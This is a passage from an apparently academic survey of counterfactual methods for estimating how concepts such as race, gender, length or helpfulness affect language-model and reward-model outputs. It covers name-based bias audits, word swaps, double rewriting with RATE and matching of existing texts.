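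Names also carry signals other than class. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested tended to favour names associated with women, older people and White people, as well as more popular names. The number of tokens (word fragments) a model splits a name into made no relevant difference. A preference for popular names will look like a preference for White applicants if an audit pairs common White names with rare Black ones.

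Distinctive names also represent only some of the people in a group. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 received a name that was more common among children of Black mothers than among children of White mothers. An effect measured with the name DaQuan may be a poor estimate of the effect for a Black applicant named Joshua.

### Recent audits with names

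Audits of language models now often use many names, but their conclusions still differ. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, so both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. The same review summarises *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects comparable to those of changing the names.

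*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In the four hiring comparisons where group differences passed the paper's statistical test, names associated with White men scored lowest. The effect was small, at most 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. In a study the paper cites, by Haim and colleagues, names associated with Black women instead led to the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. The tasks differ, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general statement about how language models treat a race or a gender.

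Morla and colleagues also checked what the names conveyed to a model, which identified the intended race almost perfectly and inferred a social status that closely followed race. They therefore describe their results as responses to everything a name conveys. However, inferred status need not affect decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats a model's tendency to link a surname with an elite university as evidence of an association, which is a narrower finding than unequal treatment.

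The range of six random numbers tends to be larger than the difference between two, even if all of them come from the same distribution. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft. They divided the range of six group scores by the difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and took it for a substantial disparity. If the groups didn't differ at all and the noise were normally distributed, the expected ratio would still be about 2.25. A fair comparison would use the range of six identical runs.

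The number of tests also grows quickly. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names, 40 for each gender in five groups, and compared all 45 pairs of the resulting ten lists. With a 5% threshold and no correction, about two of those comparisons would be significant by chance.

### Swapping words by list

A program that swaps words can use ordinary texts instead of a few invented sentences, but it then has to handle whatever people have written, and even pronouns can cause errors. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a program that always chooses "his" turns "the manager praised her" into "the manager praised his". The reverse swap seldom goes wrong, because "him" and "his" both usually become "her".

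Grammatical errors therefore occur mainly when the program turns women into men. If 30% of those edits contain an error, and each error lowers the model's score by 0.2, the apparent effect of being a man is 0.06 too low. Averaging equal numbers of edits in both directions only halves this bias. A program that first identifies each word's grammatical role can prevent most of these errors.

Lists also contain words with several meanings and miss words that ought to change. Replacing "straight" with "gay" makes nonsense of "go straight home", and a list without "actress" turns "she is an actress" into "he is an actress". Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, point out that sometimes several words have to change together, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". They measured the effect of swaps only in comments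 of at most ten tokens, where the results were more likely to make sense, so their estimates describe very short comments.

Other word swaps produce a grammatical sentence that isn't equivalent to the original. Garg and colleagues tested a classifier that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%, which is clearly a fault. But "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores, because people use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

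They expected asymmetric pairs to be more common among toxic comments, and reported results for those comments separately. Swapping identity words changed the classifier's output by an average of 0.140 for harmless comments and 0.241 for toxic ones, ignoring the direction of the change. Treating the second figure as a measure of unfairness would count some correct judgements as errors.

Training the classifier to give both versions the same score reduced the figure for toxic comments to 0.004. But the new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the old one had caught, and caught 20 that the old one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, so an effect of zero is not always the right target.

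A swap can also make a text false or impossible. If a program changes "she" to "he" in the record of a pregnant patient, the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the patient's gender. Deleting the pregnancy removes the contradiction but changes the medical facts. No edit of that record can isolate the effect of gender, so the researcher has to leave it out. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases by keeping only exam questions for which gender was irrelevant. The estimate then applies only to the kinds of text that remain, and researchers should report how many texts they excluded and why.

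### How many templates and names to use

Since a program can produce any number of pairs, the useful question is how to divide them between templates and names. Suppose a study combines $T$ templates with $N$ pairs of names, and uses every name pair in every template. If the templates and names are random samples of those that matter, the standard error of the average effect is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\nu^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{TN}}$$

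where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the effect between templates, $\nu$ is its standard deviation between name pairs and $\sigma$ is that of the remaining noise. The table uses invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 1. Each study has 10,000 pairs of texts.

| Templates | Name pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.090 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.031 |

Treating the 10,000 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.010 in every row, which is far too small even for the best design. The usual mistake is to have a long list of names and only a handful of templates. Fifty templates that differ only in their verbs won't help much either. Templates should vary in length, structure and topic, and some should resemble the documents the model will handle. Morla and colleagues cite a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions against bias reduced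 hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

It helps to choose several names per group that cover a range of class, age and popularity, and to prompt the model for what it infers from each. Crabtree and colleagues recommend testing names on people before any experiment, but in an audit of a language model, the model's inferences matter more. If the average race effect shrinks when researchers compare only names with similar class signals, they should report both figures.

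Adding templates doesn't remove a flaw they all share, such as including the word "White" where a writer would have left it out. A version of each template that doesn't mention race can reveal the flaw, as can a second set of pairs that signals race through names.

Finally, researchers should publish the effect for each template and each name alongside the average. An average effect of 0.1 could come from 50 templates that nearly all give a value close to 0.1, or from 30 that give 0.3 and 20 that give −0.2. In the second case, the sign of the effect depends on the template, and a study that used only one of the 20 would have reported the opposite bias.

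## Pairs rewritten by a language model

A program that swaps words needs a list of words to swap, and many concepts have no such list. A review's sentiment or an answer's helpfulness is spread over whole sentences, so changing it means rewriting them. A rewriter, a language model instructed to change only one concept in a text, can do this cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. But a rewriter can alter any sentence, including sentences unrelated to the concept.

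### From the causal graph to an instruction

Gat and colleagues derive the instruction from the causal graph. They tell the model to change the concept from one value to another while keeping the confounders fixed and, for a direct effect, the mediators too. For a total effect, they can instead tell it that the change might affect the mediators and common consequences.

For the lobster review, such an instruction might read: "Rewrite this review as if the service had been good. Keep its opinions of the food, the ambiance and the noise. The overall verdict may change if better service would change it." Without the last sentence, a model that edits conservatively might keep the original verdict, which would remove part of the effect.

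The prompt can also include examples of correct rewrites, or researchers can train a smaller model on human-written pairs. Gat and colleagues tried all three approaches on CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews. They used each rewriter's texts to estimate the effects of 24 concept changes on five models, and measured how far these estimates were from those based on human edits. The table gives the average of three distance measures, where 0 means perfect agreement. Using a random review with the desired concept value instead of a rewrite gives 0.66.

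| Rewriter | One rewrite per review | Average over ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Examples helped a little. Averaging over ten rewrites helped every rewriter, presumably because random differences in wording partly cancel out. T5 had an advantage because it was trained on edits from the same pool of editors whose work served as the standard, so copying their bad habits would improve its score. The experiment dates from 2023, and a current model given only an instruction might well do better than T5.

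Reber and colleagues used a shorter prompt, which asked GPT-4o to adjust a response in one respect "but change *nothing* else". They recommend reading the results and revising the prompt several times. For example, when a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added a sentence telling it not to. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes failures that are easier to spot, in which models returned a single full stop or a text much shorter than the original.

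### Changes that nobody asked for

The prompt's list of concepts to hold fixed doesn't cover everything that should stay the same. In Gat and colleagues' causal graph for restaurant reviews, style, syntax and length belong to an unobserved variable that also affects the text. A correct rewrite would keep all three unchanged, but the prompt doesn't mention them.

Reber and colleagues print random samples of their rewrites, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. In one set, GPT-4o's task was to change only the length of each answer. An answer that began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", all in lower case, became an essay-like paragraph about "the control scheme for first-person shooters", and its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. A list of the advantages of solid-state drives, run together with dashes, became a properly formatted list, and its score rose from 0.134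 to 0.174. In an answer about aluminium foil, "form heating" became "from heating", and the score rose from 0.079 to 0.095. All three rewrites are tidier as well as longer, so we can't tell from the scores which of these changes the reward model favoured.

Rewriting a response to change its sentiment could also change its facts. One answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and the negative version listed what it "is unable to" do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. In another response, vegetables that were "popular choices" became "unpopular choices". A rewrite could also replace a question with an answer. An assistant had asked what a user meant by "task rabbit", but the positive version cheerfully explained the service, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A reward model that is insensitive to sentiment might still score true statements higher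 than false ones, and answers higher than clarifying questions.

These changes can do harm because reward models respond to more than the quality of an answer. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that preserve meaning or the correct ranking, and found that the models' performance dropped substantially.

Asking the model to keep the specific features it is likely to change ("keep all spelling mistakes, the formatting and roughly the same length") may work better than telling it to change nothing else. Researchers can check this quickly by counting typos, words and list items before and after the rewrite.

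### How often rewrites succeed

Studies of rewriting usually report three figures, which *iFlip* (2026) defines. The label flip rate is the share of rewrites that change a model's predicted label. Semantic similarity compares embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each text's meaning. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the new text is to a language model, and researchers take a low value as a sign of fluency.

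None of the three detects off-target changes well. Correcting a typo, for example, hardly alters a text's meaning, so similarity stays high. It also makes the text more predictable, so the perplexity score improves. Someone who chooses a rewriter by its perplexity score may therefore choose the one that makes the most corrections of this kind.

The flip rate has a different weakness, at least as *iFlip* computes it, which is with the same model the rewrites are supposed to explain. In a study of concept effects, that would be circular. If a hiring model ignores gender, its output won't change even when the gender has been rewritten perfectly. A separate judge has to decide whether the concept changed, and the measured flip rate depends on which judge is chosen. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly use the same language models to write counterfactuals and to check them,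 and argues that a proper check needs human judgement.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and inference examples as little as possible so that the model's own prediction would flip. The flip rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. When the models were asked to name the decisive words first and then change those, their edits were smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as evidence, but fewer predictions flipped.

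Instructions that make edits succeed more often therefore tend to make them less close to the originals. The same trade-off appeared in the earlier experiment with data about incomes. But it depends on the rewriter. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, larger models succeeded much more often, and their edits stayed at least as close to the originals. Model size had a correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate and 0.32 with closeness.

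It is also hard to say how close an edit should be to the original. For the income data, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* finds the nearest possible input that flips the prediction and measures how much further the model's edit went. Nobody can search all possible film reviews, so a closeness score for text can show which of two edits is closer to the original, but not whether either is minimal.

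Success rates are much lower in specialised fields. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. One valid attempt changed the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. An invalid one turned a man with bowel inflammation into a woman, which did not affect the answer. Other invalid attempts changed too many details or merely asserted the new answer. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63.3% of cases, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly.

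These figures probably understate how well the models would change a named concept. The models had to work out what to change, whereas a researcher measuring a concept's effect would tell them. The target was the first listed option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions there may be no small change that makes that option correct. Another language model, rather than clinicians, judged whether the changes were realistic. The study is still a good reason to count failures in any field where a small edit requires expert knowledge.

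### Rewriting every text twice

Reber and colleagues' method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), lets the rewriter polish both texts in a pair instead of trying to prevent it. The rewriter changes the concept in a text and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Filandrianos (2023) had already fed edited texts back into the editor in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, but to measure the editor's consistency, whereas RATE uses the second pass to correct an estimate.

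Let $\text{Re}(x, w)$ be the rewrite of text $x$ that gives the concept the value $w$. For a text that lacks the concept, the estimated effect is

$$\delta_i = f\big(\text{Re}(x_i, 1)\big) - f\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i, 1), 0)\big)$$

For a text that has the concept, it is

$$\delta_i = f\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i, 0), 1)\big) - f\big(\text{Re}(x_i, 0)\big)$$

In both cases the version with the concept comes first. Averaging over the texts that have the concept estimates the ATT, averaging over those that lack it estimates the ATU, and averaging over all the texts estimates the ATE.

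The eight sampled answers about length that Reber and colleagues print show the correction at work. Four were labelled short and four long. These are their average scores:

| Original answers | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 (made longer) | 0.134 (made shorter again) |
| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 (made shorter) | 0.114 (made longer again) |

Comparing the originals with the first rewrites gives a length effect of 0.029 for the short answers and 0.009 for the long ones. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.004 and 0.000. Most of the apparent benefit of length in the short answers remained after GPT-4o shortened them again, so it must have come from something other than length, such as the capital letters and tidy lists. Eight answers are far too few to say how much length affects ArmoRM's scores in general.

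### Why the errors can cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a text's properties into the concept $W$, properties $Z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that every rewrite gives the concept its new value, keeps $Z$ and draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution, whichever way the concept changes. The second is that the off-target properties add to the score without interacting with anything else in the text:

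$$f = g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$$

Take a text that has the concept, and whose fixed properties are $z$. Its first rewrite lacks the concept and has off-target properties $\xi'$. Its second rewrite has the concept again and off-target properties $\xi''$. The expected difference is

$$\big[g(1,z) + \mathbb{E}\,h(\xi'')\big] - \big[g(0,z) + \mathbb{E}\,h(\xi')\big] = g(1,z) - g(0,z)$$

The two averages of $h$ cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. This leaves the true effect for the original text, because a perfect counterfactual would keep the original's spelling, so $h$ would cancel between those two texts as well. The same argument works for texts that lack the concept. If the texts are a random sample and scores are bounded, the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

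The concept-and-polish model from earlier, in which the score is 0.5 × concept + 0.8 × polish, shows what happens when the first assumption holds and when it doesn't:

| Polish of the rewrites | Score with the concept | Score without it | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 after adding the concept, 0.2 after removing it | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

In the top row, the estimate equals the true effect whatever the mix of texts in the collection. When the editor rewrote only once, this required equal numbers of additions and removals.

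Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and don't claim that every rewriter meets them. RATE can also work under weaker conditions, because the proof only needs the average of $h$ to be the same for both rewrites.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they could say in advance what the effect should be. In the planted-typo experiment described earlier, starting with a vowel should not affect the reward. The naive comparison and single rewrites both showed a false penalty for it, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

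Two reviews from the paper illustrate the calculation. One review is misspelt, starts with a vowel and scores −7.6. Its two rewrites are spelt correctly and score −5.6 each. The other review has no planted typos, starts with a consonant and scores −5.2. Its first rewrite scores −5.2 and its second −5.1. Comparing the originals with their first rewrites gives vowel effects of −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. RATE compares the first rewrites with the second rewrites, which gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

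Reber and colleagues also measured the effect of a review's length on DistilBERT, a small classifier trained to recognise sentiment, which should respond little to length. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate closely followed the strength of this link. Single rewrites and RATE both gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link grew stronger, while the RATE estimate did not.

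The last of these experiments used helpfulness as the concept, whose true effect on ArmoRM is unknown. Reber and colleagues varied what share of the helpful answers in a collection were also complex. The naive estimate rose with that share, while the RATE estimate changed less.

These results are good evidence that RATE resists misleading correlations in a collection of texts, but weaker evidence that the rewriter's own errors cancel. GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos in one pass, whichever way it changes the first letter, so the typo experiment satisfies the first assumption almost by design. Errors that fail to cancel do not always make the estimate sensitive to correlations in the data, as Reber and colleagues suggest they would. In the bottom row of the table above, RATE gives 0.74 however the originals are distributed, because it never uses their scores. That estimate could still be wrong,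 and only a test on a concept with a known effect would reveal the error.

### Errors tied to the direction of the rewrite

Rewriting twice can increase the error. Suppose again that rewrites have a polish of 0.5 after adding the concept and 0.2 after removing it. With single rewrites, additions give 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and removals give 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.62, which is closer to the true 0.5 than RATE's 0.74. RATE compares two rewritten texts, so its estimate includes the full effect of the difference in polish, whereas averaging single rewrites halves that effect because only one text in each pair is rewritten.

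The answer about the criminal justice degree is a real example. The negative version was false, and the second rewrite, which scored 0.109, made the answer true again. RATE attributes the whole difference of 0.070 to sentiment, although much of it may be a penalty for factual errors. If negative rewrites tend to be less accurate than positive ones, adding more pairs would not remove this error.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the two directions of rewriting, adding a behaviour and removing it, differ. A model proposes behaviours that might explain why one of two responses scored higher. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and a rewrite succeeds if the score moves as expected. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 17 of the 18 combinations of reward model and explaining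 model that the researchers trained, for example in 65.3% of cases compared with 58.6%. A rewriter that polishes everything would produce this pattern, because polish raises scores whether the behaviour is being added or removed. RATE would correct for that. But a rewriter that is worse at removing behaviours than adding them would produce the same pattern, and RATE would then underestimate the effect.

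The ATT and the ATU can agree despite the error, as they can with other off-target changes that reverse with the concept, so researchers have to compare the rewrites themselves. If rewrites with the concept are consistently longer, tidier or more accurate than rewrites without it, the first assumption is false.

### Errors that build up

The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to be no more polished than the first. Spelling probably meets this requirement, because a text without typos has none left to correct. Other changes may continue. If each rewrite raises polish by another 0.5, RATE gives these results:

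| Original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the concept | 0.9 (has it, polish 0.5) | 0.8 (lacks it, polish 1.0) | 0.1 |
| Has the concept | 0.4 (lacks it, polish 0.5) | 1.3 (has it, polish 1.0) | 0.9 |

Single rewrites would have given estimates of 0.9 for texts that lack the concept and 0.1 for texts that have it. RATE, which rewrites each text twice, only swaps the two errors. If 80% of the texts lack the concept, the average estimate is 0.74 with single rewrites and 0.26 with RATE.

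A third rewrite can reveal this problem and largely correct it. If the original text lacks the concept, the third rewrite has the concept and a polish of 1.5, so it scores 1.7. The first and third rewrites average 1.3, and subtracting the second rewrite's 0.8 gives the correct 0.5. This method removes all of the error only if each rewrite adds the same amount of polish, but it still removes most of the error if later rewrites add less.

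Rewriting can also make the concept itself stronger. In the vegetable example, "popular choices" became "unpopular choices" and then "unique and exciting options!" An answer about fish soup was labelled negative although it called bouillabaisse a "great example". The first rewrite changed this to "wonderful", and the second changed it to "disappointing". The original and the first rewrite differ by only 0.002 in score, while the two rewrites differ by 0.052. RATE therefore measures the change from disappointing to wonderful, which is much larger than any change needed to reverse the original's sentiment. Asking readers to rate the strength of the sentiment in all three texts would show how common this is.

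A second rewrite can't always restore information that the first one removed. If the first rewrite makes a recipe less helpful by deleting the quantities, the second has to invent new ones. The helpful version in the pair may then contain errors that the original didn't, which would make the ATT for helpfulness too low.

### When more helpful means longer

A language model can hardly make an answer more helpful without adding words, especially if the prompt asks for "additional relevant information". In Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model improved the accuracy of an answer about global warming by adding explanations of how gases trap heat and how dark surfaces absorb it. The paper acknowledges that other attributes may change along with the intended one.

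Suppose helpfulness raises a reward by 0.5 and every additional 100 words raise it by 0.2. If the helpful version is always 100 words longer, RATE estimates the effect of helpfulness as 0.7 instead of 0.5. The rewriter adds the extra words whenever it adds helpfulness and cuts them whenever it removes helpfulness, so their effect doesn't cancel out.

Whether 0.7 is wrong depends on the estimand. Length is a consequence of helpfulness here, so 0.7 is the total effect. A researcher who wants the direct effect has to hold length fixed, and can ask the rewriter to do so. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does this for vagueness. Its prompt for making a vague answer specific asks for more depth on one aspect at roughly the same length.

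Holding length fixed makes the texts less typical. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, point out that length and content usually change together in natural answers, so a pair that separates them must contain at least one unusual text. As with other implausible texts, the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model responds to ordinary ones.

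### When the effect differs in polished text

RATE compares two polished texts, and the second assumption is that this doesn't change the effect. In the earlier example where the effect depends on polish, RATE would give 0.7, the effect in polished texts, instead of 0.5. That may suit a developer whose reward model scores only another language model's output, but probably not someone auditing a model that reads CVs or customer complaints.

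This assumption is easier to test than the one about direction. The researcher can use a program to insert the same typos into both rewrites, then score them again. If the difference between their scores changes noticeably, the effect depends on spelling, and the researcher should report it separately for clean and misspelt texts. Comparing originals with and without typos wouldn't work, because the rewriter corrects all the typos before RATE compares the texts.

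### How much reward models care about length

Developers have long suspected that reward models prefer long answers whatever their content. RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did, so Reber and colleagues conclude that this "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also tested a reward model from the company NCSOFT that was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including its preference for length. According to RATE, the new model reduced that preference by less than it seemed to, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

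Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't by itself prove RATE right. RATE's estimate is more credible because the method succeeded in the experiments with known effects. But the reservations above apply especially to length, because a rewriter can't lengthen a text without adding something.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE on four reward models and found a modest preference for length. GPT-4o answered 100 questions, lengthened each answer and then shortened it again. On average, the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. If the score differences are normally distributed, their mean is about a quarter of their standard deviation, which is consistent with a small effect. With only 100 questions, the 60.1% could easily be off by several points. Human judges preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, so a reward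 model can respond weakly to length and still favor it far more than people do.

The study also shows why researchers should publish the exact prompts for both rewrites. Its most extreme result is that reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. In the appendix, the GPT-4o prompt for undoing the list formatting is word for word the prompt for undoing sycophancy, an instruction to remove language meant to agree with the user. This is probably a mistake in the appendix. If the researchers did use that prompt, the pairs for list formatting would have differed in flattery and perhaps not in formatting.

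The instruction to make an answer longer is a compound treatment, because it can change the content as well as the length. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version has 41 words, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol and uses more technical language. Kim and colleagues lengthen answers by inserting filler and repeating sentences, and use a classifier to check that the meaning has stayed the same. Their method measures the effect of saying the same thing in more words, whereas a rewrite like the exercise example also includes the effect of added content.

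Padding and added detail may change a reward in opposite directions. If padding lowers it by 0.1 and added detail raises it by 0.3, and a rewriter does each half the time, the estimated effect of length will average 0.1, which matches neither. Kim and colleagues also create pairs of equal length that differ in content. Reporting the effect of padding, the effect of detail at a fixed length, and the effect of both together is much more useful to a developer than reporting a single figure for length.

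### Criticisms of RATE's scope

Later papers have mostly criticised what RATE leaves out rather than its assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues object that methods for evaluating reward models, including RATE, don't directly make those models more robust. They train a reward model on rewritten answers, and also teach it to score two answers equally when both are paired with an unrelated question. The equal scores are meant to teach the model to ignore whatever else differs between the answers. Training this way raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.3%.

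He and colleagues object that the researcher has to name the attributes in advance. A broad attribute such as helpfulness may hide the specific behaviour that a reward model responds to, and researchers won't measure attributes they haven't thought of. Their system proposes behaviours for each pair of responses and keeps those that raise the score when added and lower it when removed. Requiring both is a sensible safeguard, because if the rewriter merely polishes the text, removals would tend not to lower the score. It doesn't protect against errors that reverse with the direction of the rewrite, such as making an answer more accurate while adding a behaviour and less accurate while removing it. The system could suggest which concepts to study, and RATE could then estimate their average effects.

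## Pairs matched from existing texts

Rewriters polish and pad because they have to produce new sentences. Matching avoids this by pairing the original with an existing text, so neither text contains an oddity like the "frustratingly square" clothes. But the two texts usually have different authors and may have little in common beyond the properties the researcher matched on.

### A real review with the right labels

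The lobster review is positive about the food and the ambiance, negative about the service, and doesn't mention noise. To estimate the effect of good service, a researcher can look for a real review that is positive about all three and doesn't mention noise either. Gat and colleagues give an invented example of a match: "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." All four labels are right, but this review mentions pizza instead of lobster and atmosphere instead of decor, and it calls the food "great" instead of "excellent."

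Abraham and colleagues call this method Approx. It randomly picks an original CEBaB review with the labels the counterfactual should have, then subtracts the model's output on the starting review from its output on the matched review. A classifier predicts the labels with a macro-F1 of about 0.87, a score that combines missed labels and false alarms and equals 1 when predictions are perfect.

Four aspects with three possible values each give 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues searched about 730 reviews, or nine per combination on average. Real reviews aren't spread evenly, so some combinations had no match.

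Matching on four labels may not be enough. In their causal graph, Gat and colleagues assume that a review's style and length are unrelated to how good the restaurant was. If that is true, matched reviews differ in length only by chance, and the differences average out over many pairs. But if angry diners write longer reviews, the good-service matches will tend to be shorter than the originals, and the estimate will include the model's response to length.

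The labels are also coarse. "Positive" covers everything from decent food to the best meal of someone's life. Restaurants with good service may also have better food, so the matches may praise the food more warmly than the originals do, even when both have the same label, and averaging over many pairs wouldn't remove the difference.

### A baseline that was hard to beat

Abraham and colleagues compared Approx with seven other ways of estimating individual concept effects. The classifier in their main experiment gives a probability to each of the five star ratings, so an effect is a list of five changes. They measured how far each method's list was from the list obtained with a human edit. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference only their sizes. These are the errors for the classifier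 built on BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Uses one real review with the right labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from the four labels by regression, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the model's internal representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
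| Naive comparison | Subtracts the average outputs of two groups of reviews | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a direction in the representation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the representation so that it lacks the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

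Most methods did not beat Approx, which was the best at estimating the size of an effect and nearly the best at estimating its direction, but S-Learner was clearly better on L2. The comparison favoured Approx and S-Learner because they used predicted labels for all four aspects and knew which value the concept was changing to. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they had no good way to handle a change from bad service to good.

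On L2, Approx was barely better than the naive comparison, which ignores confounders, probably because its estimates are noisy. The dish, length and tone of a single matched review affect each estimate, whereas the naive comparison and S-Learner average over many reviews. A method can therefore control for confounders and still give a poor estimate for a particular text.

### Training on matched pairs

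Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, put such matches to better use by training a second model, the proxy, to imitate the model they wanted to explain. In the simpler of their two versions, the proxy receives the original review followed by a special token that stands for a change, such as "service becomes positive", and learns to predict what the explained model would output for the counterfactual review. After training, the proxy can estimate the effect of a change without any counterfactual text.

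The researchers trained one set of proxies on 19,684 pairs that included human edits, and another on 74,574 pairs of existing reviews that differed in one label. These are the errors of the simpler version for the BERT classifier:

| Source of the estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Proxy trained on matched pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
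| Proxy trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Proxies trained on matched pairs beat every earlier method, although a single match had an L2 error of 0.81. The proxy is trained on many matches for similar reviews, so it learns something close to their average, and much of the noise cancels.

Even so, the proxy trained on human edits did much better with about a quarter as many pairs. The number of matched pairs is also misleading because they all came from 1,755 reviews, so each review and its peculiarities appear about 85 times on average. But human edits were also the standard for scoring, so the proxy trained on them may have had the same advantage as the rewriter T5.

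Wu and colleagues also used both kinds of pairs as examples in prompts that asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write counterfactuals. For a classifier based on an older type of network, the L2 error was 0.49 when the examples were human edits and 0.76 when they were matched reviews. A matched pair shows GPT-3 two unrelated reviews, so it poorly demonstrates how to change one thing and leave the rest alone.

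### Ways to match, and texts without a match

Economists and medical researchers have long matched workers and patients in the same way. They use the term "covariates" for the properties they match on. Suppose we want to match reviews on length and how warmly they praise the food, as well as on the labels.

Exact matching pairs texts that have the same value for every covariate. This works for labels but less well for word counts, because few reviews have exactly, say, 83 words. Coarsened exact matching sorts values into bins, such as under 50, 50 to 150, and over 150 words, and pairs texts that share a bin for every covariate. Reviews of 51 and 149 words can then match, even though reviews of 49 and 51 words can't.

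Nearest-neighbour matching uses all the covariates to compute the distance between texts and picks the closest text. The result depends on the covariates' units. If length is in words and praise is on a scale from 0 to 3, a difference of ten words outweighs the entire range of praise. Researchers therefore usually rescale the covariates first. Propensity-score matching reduces all the covariates to one number, the estimated probability that a text with those covariates has the concept, and pairs texts with similar probabilities.

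A nearest neighbour always exists, even if it is very far away. Researchers can set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop any text with no match within it. The estimate then describes only the remaining texts. If the effect is 0.5 for the 80% of reviews that are ordinary and 1.0 for the 20% that are unusual, the average over all reviews is 0.6. A caliper that drops the unusual reviews gives 0.5, even if every remaining match is perfect.

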